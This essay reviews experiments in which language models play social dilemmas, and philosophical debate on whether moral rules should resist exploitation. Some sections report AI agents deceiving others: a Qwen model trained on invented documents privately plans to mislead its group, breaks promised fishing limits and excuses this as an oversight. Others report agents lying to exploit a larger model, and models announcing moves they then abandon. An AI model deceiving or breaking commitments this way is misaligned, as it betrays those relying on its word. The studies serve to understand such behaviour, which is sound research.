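Experimenters usually leave ethics out of the prompt, but Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, presented the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game as business decisions in which defecting meant misreporting earnings to a partner, violating users' privacy or harming the environment. Nine models played against one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected.

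The share of moral choices ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Every model cooperated more than it did in a neutral version of the games. GPT-4o's share rose from 20.1% in the neutral version to 68.1%.

A high score isn't clearly good, however. The measure counts cooperation as moral whatever the opponent does, so a model that played tit for tat would score only about 50%. GPT-4o-mini must have cooperated with defectors at least about half the time to reach 76.3%, even if it always cooperated with cooperators. Some games ended early if a player's earnings fell too low, and GPT-4o-mini avoided this in only 51.9% of the rounds in which it was at risk. Qwen had the lowest score, which means that it defected against cooperators most of the time.

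The models differed in how much their opponent's behaviour affected their choices. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest to copying its opponent, and the opponent's type was the best predictor of its choices. The opponent's type was among the weakest predictors for Llama 3.3 70B, which behaved erratically. DeepSeek-R1 contributed less when playing with a defector in the public goods game about the environment, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it defected against almost every opponent.

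Retaliation also harms different people in each of these stories. Misreporting earnings to a partner who has done the same hurts only the partner, while violating users' privacy because a competitor did so hurts the users. Backmann and colleagues found that models behaved most morally towards the business partner and least morally where privacy was at stake, so they were most likely to defect in a case where doing so would harm outsiders.

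### One exploiter in a group

In a group, retaliation against an exploiter can also hurt cooperators. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained some copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports claiming that most people use AI to exploit others, and trained other copies on claims that most people use it to help others. They then put one of these copies in a fishing simulation with four ordinary Qwen agents.

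The lake held 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken and talked about it. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons, so the group could take 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. The fish always lasted the full 12 months in groups of five ordinary agents. They also lasted in 14 of 15 groups with one agent trained on the favourable documents, but in none of the 15 groups with one trained on the unfavourable documents, where they lasted 3.7 months on average.

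The antisocial agent depleted the lake from the first month, taking an average of 23.3 tons while the others took 10 each. That left 36.7 tons, which grew back to 73.3. For the lake to recover fully by the following month, the five agents together could then take no more than 23.3 tons. The ordinary agents could object or fish less, but they couldn't exclude the exploiter, and fishing more in retaliation would have emptied the lake sooner.

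Talking didn't protect the other agents either. In every run, the antisocial agent's private notes for the first month included a plan to mislead them. In months after it had promised to keep to a limit, it exceeded that limit 82% of the time. In one run it agreed to take 10 tons but privately settled on 12, because it could pass off such a small excess as an oversight. It apologised, did the same the next month, and the lake collapsed the month after.

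Favourable beliefs about people also had drawbacks. In a separate game, the model could send some of its 10 dollars to another player, who received triple the amount and could return some or none of it. After seeing a record of three exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the model trained on favourable documents sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, it sent 4.30 dollars on average, despite having more evidence against the player. The model trained on unfavourable documents sent almost nothing. Groups consisting only of the favourably trained model also emptied the lake in 9 of 15 runs, so favourable beliefs about people did not make the agents good at managing a shared resource.

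### Training a model to stop when exploited

Standard methods of training language models by having them play each other don't teach them to cooperate. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) first used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own points. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models all learned to play greedily in three games, even where they had started out fairly cooperative.

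The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. A player's advantage in a round is how much better things turned out for it than expected. Ordinary training encourages a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the partner's advantage, A₂. Leaving out the discounting of time, the weight on a move is

A₁ + β × A₂ × (the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages),

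where β sets the strength of the new term. Suppose β is 1, and a move costs the agent 1 and benefits the partner by 3. If the agent's earlier advantages add up to +2, the weight is −1 + 3 × 2 = 5, so training encourages the generous move. If they add up to −2, the weight is −1 − 6 = −7, and training discourages it. The agent therefore learns to help a partner when things have been going well for it and to stop when they have been going badly. It trained against its current self and a store of its earlier versions, so that it would not adapt to just one opponent.

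Trust-and-Split, the hardest of the three games, requires communication. Each player draws rock, paper or scissors without seeing the other's hand. Each coin on offer is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, and then each asks for a number of coins. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5 points a round. If they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take the coins, each averages about 50.

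| Agent (Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters) | Score with its own kind | Score against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Trained with Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The second row shows the utilitarian reward again, with the usual result. The third agent gave up some cooperation with its own kind, but it earned only 1.3 points less against a greedy partner than it would have by being greedy too. Greedy agents earned only 30.0 against it, while agents trained on both players' points earned 37.1. However, it took some advantage of those cooperative agents, who never retaliated, and earned 44.9 against them.

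Piche and colleagues also approximated the best reply to a model, which few experiments with language models have done. They froze the model and trained a new agent to earn as much as possible against it. When the frozen model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI set to reason only briefly, the new agent steadily learned to exploit it. For example, the agent claimed that scissors beat rock, and the much larger model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 Nano ended similarly. Against the agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent learned to cooperate.

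The method isn't yet dependable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and when the same settings were tried on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed answers. Training also requires information about how well the partner is doing, though the finished agent doesn't need it. An agent that withstands one kind of learner might still lose to a more capable one.

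### Gossip among strangers

A model that stops cooperating once exploited can still lose something to every new exploiter it meets. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents warn each other. In their main game, one agent can give up an amount c so that another gains a larger amount b. The agents then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. After each meeting, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

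Suppose everyone helps only agents who haven't been reported for refusing to help. A donor who refuses saves c now but loses b in the next round, when it would have been the recipient. Helping is worthwhile if δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b. If the donor gives up 1 point and the recipient gains 5, a δ of 0.2 is enough. The argument fails if the agents know which round is the last. It also fails if they all ignore the gossip, in which case defecting forever is also an equilibrium.

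Zhu and colleagues tested eight language models and found that gossip consistently increased cooperation. Persistent defectors attracted negative messages, and the other agents gradually stopped helping them. Groups also kept cooperating when some members colluded to spread false reports, because agents compared the gossip with their own experience. For example, an agent that has just helped somebody knows that a report of its refusal is a lie and can discount that source in future. Other agents may have no such evidence, so a large enough group of liars could presumably still do harm.

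Open-ended messages did more to support cooperation than a simple good or bad mark. A plausible reason is that image scoring treats punishing a defector the same as cheating a cooperator, while a written message can record that the donor refused because the recipient had refused others.

Models that reason at length before answering followed the incentives more closely, cooperating when their reputation mattered and defecting when it didn't. Some chat models cooperated even without gossip, when nobody would learn of a refusal. GPT-4o Mini did so 36% of the time.

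### Wording, familiarity and stated principles

Rewording a prompt tends to have little effect on a model's behaviour as long as the meaning stays the same. When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased their prompts for two models, the share of moral choices changed by only 1.8 points on average. The models that Sajja and colleagues tested also behaved much the same when the business in the prompt was changed from catering to hotel cleaning or computer hosting. Changing the goal in the prompt did affect the results. For example, an instruction not to defect cut the rate of broken contracts. Small models are more sensitive to how a prompt is written. Piche and colleagues found that the required answer format could affect a model's behaviour, and they settled on one format that worked.

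Familiarity with the game is harder to rule out. Most of these studies hide the name of the Prisoner's Dilemma and relabel its moves, but a capable model could still recognise payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and recall that tit for tat won Axelrod's tournaments. One of Piche and colleagues' tests suggests how much this could matter. When they prompted an untrained model to reciprocate, it played much like tit for tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to sustain robust cooperation in the two less familiar games, where it had to work out for itself what counts as a defection. Good results in the Prisoner's Dilemma alone may therefore overstate how well a model would protect itself in a negotiation.

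A model that states a cooperative principle may also fail to act on it. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others and then chose what to do. Claude Opus 4.6 never deviated from its announced move in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, but it deviated 61.9% of the time in a Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick's deviation rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6% across the games. In the games with the most deviations, the private plan had usually already described the deviation.

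Not all of these broken promises were exploitation. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, the Llama agents nearly always announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal. Counting only broken promises would make the two groups look about the same.

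Models did not reliably learn whom to believe over ten rounds. When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and were still there in the last.

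## Should a moral rule have to resist exploitation?

The agents that lost most in these games were often doing what their rules required. Whether that counts against the rules is a moral question, and scores alone can't answer it. Someone who thinks it does might argue as follows:

1. A moral rule should work among people who do not all follow it.
2. A rule that rewards exploiters works badly among such people.
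3. A good moral rule must therefore limit what exploiters gain.

"Work" could mean earning points or doing good, and the argument looks stronger than it is when the two run together.

### Rules for people who may not follow them

Consequentialists who judge rules by their results have the most reason to accept the first premise. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), looks for the code of rules that would have the best expected consequences if about 90% of people in each new generation accepted it. If he assumed 100% acceptance, the code would not need rules for deterring or punishing people who reject it. He admits the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary.

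The assumed acceptance rate can affect which rule comes out best. Suppose that each move in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a 1% chance of going wrong, that people who reject the rule always defect, and that only its followers' points count. At δ = 0.9, unconditional cooperation earns its followers more than tit for tat does if fewer than about 9% of people reject the rule, so tit for tat does better at Hooker's 10%. But contrite tit for tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes, overtakes unconditional cooperation once about 1% reject the rule. If contrite tit for tat is among the candidates, assuming 90% or 95% acceptance makes little difference.

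Derek Parfit discusses a similar problem in *On What Matters* (2011). Pacifism does very well if one imagines everyone following it, because nobody would suffer violence, but it does badly when a few people are aggressors. One could add an exception for cases where others have used violence. But then a rule such as "never use violence unless someone else has, and in that case do whatever you like" also passes the universalizing test, because nobody in the imagined world ever uses the exception. Grim trigger passes for the same reason. Parfit proposes testing a rule at lower levels of compliance as well as at full compliance.

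Kantians have more reason to resist the premise, since Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where the intended victim is hiding. In "The Right to Lie: Kant on Dealing with Evil" (1986), Christine Korsgaard argues that Kant's own universal law test would permit the lie. The murderer conceals his purpose and assumes you don't know it, so the lie would deceive him even if everyone told it in such cases. Kant's requirement to treat people as ends in themselves is stricter and forbids the lie. Korsgaard proposes a two-level theory in which the stricter requirement is an ideal to live by, but people may depart from it when following it would make them instruments of someone else's evil. Even then, they should act in ways that keep the ideal within reach. In a repeated game, that would presumably permit defecting against an exploiter, but not punishing one so severely that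 cooperation could never resume.

Some duties seem to hold no matter how others behave. Most people think an army may not torture prisoners even if its enemy does. A rule against firing on hostages rewards exploiters, because it gives the enemy a reason to take them, but many people would still want an army to keep it. They might look for other ways to discourage hostage-taking, but they wouldn't conclude that the rule was wrong if they found none.

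### What is wrong with rewarding exploiters

The second premise is plainly true if "works badly" means that followers of the rule earn few points. But earning points is a poor test of morality. Tit for tat owed its win in Axelrod's first tournament to two other entrants, and the moral case for reciprocity can hardly depend on whether those two took part.

A rule could also work badly by moral standards, but those standards may count the exploiter's welfare too. A food bank that gives to anyone who asks will feed some people who could have paid. Checking everyone's income would stop them, but it would also turn away hungry people who can't produce the right documents. The charity might reasonably accept some cheating to avoid this. It would have less reason to do so if the cheats emptied the shelves before others arrived, or if easy success led them to cheat elsewhere.

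Eliminating all exploitation might even make cooperation less stable. Jiborn (2007), in *Partial Compliance*, argues that a small but steady supply of new defectors puts unconditional cooperators at a disadvantage and so stops them from spreading by drift among tit for tat players. His model leaves out mistakes, which give unconditional cooperators an advantage. With a 1% error rate and δ = 0.9, defectors would have to make up about 6% of the population to stop unconditional cooperators from spreading, which is not a very small share.

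In Jiborn's second model, strangers can give up c so that someone else gains b, and they know beforehand how likely it is that a refusal will damage their reputation. He shows that a population can be stable if its members help people in good standing whenever that risk is at least m, and cheat otherwise. The condition is

m × (the chance that a meeting carries at least that risk) = c/b.

Suppose the risk is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and c is 16% of b. Then m can be 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and people cheat in a fifth of their meetings with partners in good standing. Some cheats get caught, so checking reputations remains worthwhile and unconditional cooperators do worse than everyone else. If the norm excused low-risk cheating, nobody would ever be guilty and this protection would disappear. Jiborn concludes that a strict norm that people only partly obey may be the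 best available, and calls this "organized hypocrisy".

The same equation has a second solution at m = 0.8, where people cheat four times out of five, so the hypocrisy could be much worse than he suggests. Deliberate cheating may also be unnecessary, because in the moral systems that Peña and colleagues studied, mistakes alone put some people in bad standing, which gave discriminating players an advantage over unconditional cooperators.

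Even if these objections are right, rewarding exploiters still counts against a rule to the extent that it harms people, including the exploiters' later victims. Other moral reasons can outweigh this, as they do in the hostage case.

### Cooperating only with the like-minded

David Gauthier tried to use self-interest alone to derive a morality that resists exploitation. One attraction of the project is that it doesn't rely on affection, which others can abuse. Annette Baier, a critic whose review he quotes in *Moral Artifice* (1988), agreed that moralities based on kinship and affection carry "the dangers of exploitation and subjection". She thought nobody had yet solved the problem.

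In 1967, Gauthier wrote that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. By the time of *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he thought he had been wrong. An egoist does well in fixed surroundings, such as a shop with posted prices. But other people base their choices partly on what they expect the egoist to do, and they won't cooperate with someone they expect to defect. Gauthier saw that he had to show that each individual egoist would do better by becoming moral, because egoists could do badly as a group even if each was doing the best possible for himself. He claims that a rational person in a cooperative situation would act on a moral principle, "provided he or she expected others to do likewise."

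*Morals by Agreement* (1986) calls this person a constrained maximiser. Constrained maximisers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate and defect against straightforward maximisers, who would exploit them. Whether this pays in a single round depends on how well people can read each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, a the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and f the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools one of them. In all other cases both players defect. With the payoffs used here, constrained maximisers earn more if

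a/f > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

When players who accept constraint are half the population, they benefit from it only if they recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as exploiters fool them. If they recognise each other in 80% of their meetings, exploiters must fool them less than 32% of the time. The required ratio rises to 6.5 when they are a tenth of the population, and it never falls below 2. People who can't read dispositions at all have a ratio of 1, so constraint never benefits them.

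Ken Binmore attacks this step of the argument in *Playing Fair* (1994), arguing that defection is the rational move in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. If players could commit themselves to a disposition and display it, they would be playing a different game, and real people can't reliably do either. He makes a similar objection to arguments that two rational players must make the same choice and should therefore both cooperate. A player deciding whether to defect has to consider what would happen if the other player cooperated. Computer programs that can read each other's code come closer to what Gauthier needs, provided they run the code they show.

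MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates two steps in the argument: that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards others who have it, and that it is rational to act on the disposition once you have it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit accepts that a disposition can be worth acquiring but denies that this makes it rational to act on it. He imagines a man enslaved by someone who threatens to blow up the island they share. It would be rational for the slave to become someone who ignores threats, and to let his captor see this, because the captor would then have nothing to gain by making them. But if the captor makes a threat anyway and is certain to carry it out, ignoring it will kill them both. A duty to retaliate raises the same problem whenever deterrence has failed.

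Even if both steps succeed, the result may fall short of justice. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, points out that the argument so far supports trustworthiness in exchanges that benefit both sides, but a just person also gives and demands a fair share. A merely trustworthy agent could accept a threefold extorter's terms indefinitely, because it does better under them than under mutual defection. Gauthier therefore argues separately that rational people will comply only with reasonably fair terms.

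His theory also gives a selfish person no reason to spare people who have nothing to offer, such as the very young or the severely ill, and many critics think this is its worst fault. The theory also relies on an agreement that nobody actually made. Baumard, André and Sperber (2013) ask why people should behave as if they had made it, and explore the possibility that natural selection produced a sense of fairness. If it did, that would explain why people feel bound by fair terms, but it wouldn't give someone who lacks the feeling a reason to comply.

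Binmore looks for cooperation in repeated games, where self-interest can support it without any special theory of rationality. He uses fairness to choose among the many possible equilibria. An encyclopedia entry on the field, *Artificial Morality*, similarly describes the task of ethics as selecting among feasible norms. Requiring resistance to exploitation rules out some norms but isn't enough to select one. For example, one player always cooperating while the other defects every second round is also an equilibrium, and rejecting it takes a moral standard.

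### Danielson's "moral monster"

Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates even with unconditional cooperators, whom it could safely exploit. Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), asked why a rational agent should be so generous. He wrote programs that could recognise each other's strategies before playing. His "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when it must to secure the other player's cooperation, so it defects against anyone who would cooperate regardless. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the two agents to merchants. Gauthier's always sells at a reasonable price, while Danielson's does so only if the customer bargains.

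Gauthier replied that such an agent would be a moral monster. Danielson argued in defence that people who cooperate with everyone provide exploiters with victims, and that Gauthier's agents help those victims survive. The table shows the payoffs when all players can read each other's strategies. "A discriminating player" means another member of the same type in the first two rows, and a member of either type in the last.

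| Payoff to | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a discriminating player | Against an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier's agent | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Danielson's agent | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Exploiter | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In a population of Gauthier's agents, unconditional cooperators and exploiters, Gauthier's agents earn more than exploiters only if they outnumber the unconditional cooperators. If Danielson's agents replace Gauthier's, they earn more than exploiters however many unconditional cooperators there are. So Danielson's defence is correct as a claim about which strategies can keep exploiters out.

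It is much less convincing as a moral defence. Philipps recounts an analogy with a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields so that the foxes will starve. He objects that the same reasoning, applied to people, would support removing asylum seekers to deprive neo-Nazis of targets. Exploitation is bad because it harms its victims, so a policy that prevents it by harming potential victims defeats its own purpose.

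Danielson's agent is robust, but it is also an exploiter in the ordinary sense. It takes 3 points from each unconditional cooperator and gains 2, and it would do the same in a population with no other exploiters. One could argue that unconditional cooperators share the blame, because their generosity sustains exploiters who then harm other people. This could justify warning them or even refusing to deal with them, but an agent that was really trying to protect others would stop when the danger had passed, and would use a gentler method if one were available. The merchant seems less monstrous mainly because the stakes are low and the customer can shop elsewhere.

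### Revising "never harm a cooperator"

The rule "never harm a cooperator" would exclude Danielson's agent. But if we read it as the conditional-cooperation norm, it doesn't specify how to respond to defectors. To make the rule robust, a designer has to settle at least six questions. The table gives one possible set of clauses.

| Matter to settle | Clause to add |
|---|---|
| What counts as a wrong | Defecting against a partner in good standing is a wrong, unless the player was unable to cooperate. |
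| Whether retaliation is required | The victim must answer a wrong by defecting. |
| The limit | The victim defects for one round, and never where this would harm outsiders or ruin something both players depend on. |
| Return to good standing | An offender who cooperates during the punishment is in good standing again. Otherwise the punishment is repeated. |
| Errors | One apparent wrong in any 20 rounds goes unpunished. |
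| Leaving | After three punishments in a row without amends, the victim stops dealing with the offender and truthfully tells others why. |

The definition of a wrong uses a partner's standing because a single move is poor evidence of how someone behaves. The threefold extorter cooperates in about 64% of rounds against an unconditional cooperator, and the original rule would protect it after each of those rounds. Using standing also excuses justified punishment. But the agent has to judge other people, and it may condemn someone who sincerely disagrees about what cooperation requires. The exception for people who can't cooperate protects those whom Gauthier's theory leaves out. It also gives exploiters a reason to pretend to be helpless, and if the agent demands proof, some people who really are helpless won't be able to give it.

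If retaliation is compulsory, the agent can't show mercy, even when its partner is desperate or when punishment can't change what the partner does. If retaliation were only permitted, the agent could show mercy, but partners could learn to rely on it. A stricter norm would also condemn anyone who spares an offender, which Jiborn describes as harsh on the meek. The clause in the table leaves out this condemnation, despite its advantages in Peña and colleagues' study. Lenient people may spread as a result, but this is accepted because treating mercy towards others as an offence is a large sacrifice for a society to make for stability.

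One round of punishment is proportionate in a fairly exact sense. In the original defection, the victim lost 3 points and the offender gained 2. If the offender cooperates while being punished, the offender loses 3 and the victim gains 2. Baumard and colleagues note that people commonly expect punishment to be proportionate to the crime. Under grim trigger, however, a single defection makes the offender and the victim each lose 18 points in later rounds at δ = 0.9.

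However, proportionate punishment may not deter people who often escape it. At δ = 0.9, an offender loses an expected 2.7 points from one round of punishment, which outweighs the 2-point gain only if victims detect at least 74% of defections. If they detect half, it takes two rounds of punishment to deter defection. Offenders who are caught then suffer more harm than they inflicted, partly to make up for the offenders who aren't caught.

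Retaliation can also do great damage when the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Philipps describes two Dutch farmers whose fields lie behind the same dike. Either can reinforce it alone before a storm, but if each refuses because the other does, both fields flood. He is also uneasy about a driver who insists on going at a green light while another car is running the red. Under the limit in the table, the farmer would reinforce the dike and the driver would brake. But someone who can put outsiders or a common good at risk could then exploit the agent without fear of retaliation.

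An easy return to good standing allows cooperation to resume, but it requires victims to deal again with people who have wronged them. It also assumes that the offender can make up for the wrong, which is simple when losses are measured in points but much harder after a betrayal or an injury. An offender with too few points to cooperate through a round of punishment stays in bad standing, while one with more points can accept the punishment and defect again. At δ = 0.6, repeating this cycle earns more than cooperating, as it does against tit for tat. Punishing repeat offenders more heavily would help, but their past mistakes would then count against them for longer.

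The clause about errors matters most to innocent people. Suppose that an agent misreads 1% of moves, that 1% of strangers always defect, and that the rest always cooperate. In the first round, half of the apparent defections will come from cooperators, because there are 99 times as many of them. If the agent retaliates only after two apparent defections in a row, about 1% of the people it punishes will be innocent. When 5% of strangers defect, waiting reduces the innocent share from 16% to about 0.2%. Mistaken retaliation therefore makes up a larger share of all retaliation where exploiters are rare, so a rule that has driven out exploiters needs to make agents wait longer before they retaliate.

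Ignoring one apparent defection every 20 rounds also prevents most of the feuds that arise when contrite players disagree about what happened. With the same error rate, a player has about a 1.7% chance of misreading two or more of a partner's 20 cooperative moves. But an exploiter who knows the allowance can defect once every 20 rounds and average 3.1 points, while the agent averages 2.85. Forgiving a random quarter of defections instead would remove that gain at δ = 0.9, but it would mean punishing one person and pardoning another for the same act, which seems unfair even if neither could have predicted the result.

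The last clause stops an agent from forever punishing a partner that won't change. A constant defector would get two rounds of cooperation and three of retaliation before the agent left. If the agent then found a cooperative partner for the rest of the match, it could expect 19.9 points in total at δ = 0.9, compared with 8.1 if it stayed and kept defecting. Leaving harms the offender less than endless retaliation might, but unless the agent warns others, the offender moves on to someone else. Warnings protect strangers but can ruin a person's reputation over a misunderstanding. Leaving can also be cruel when the other party depends on the relationship. A parent, a doctor or the only employer in a town may have to tolerate more exploitation than a trader would, so a rule for them would need to allow for it.
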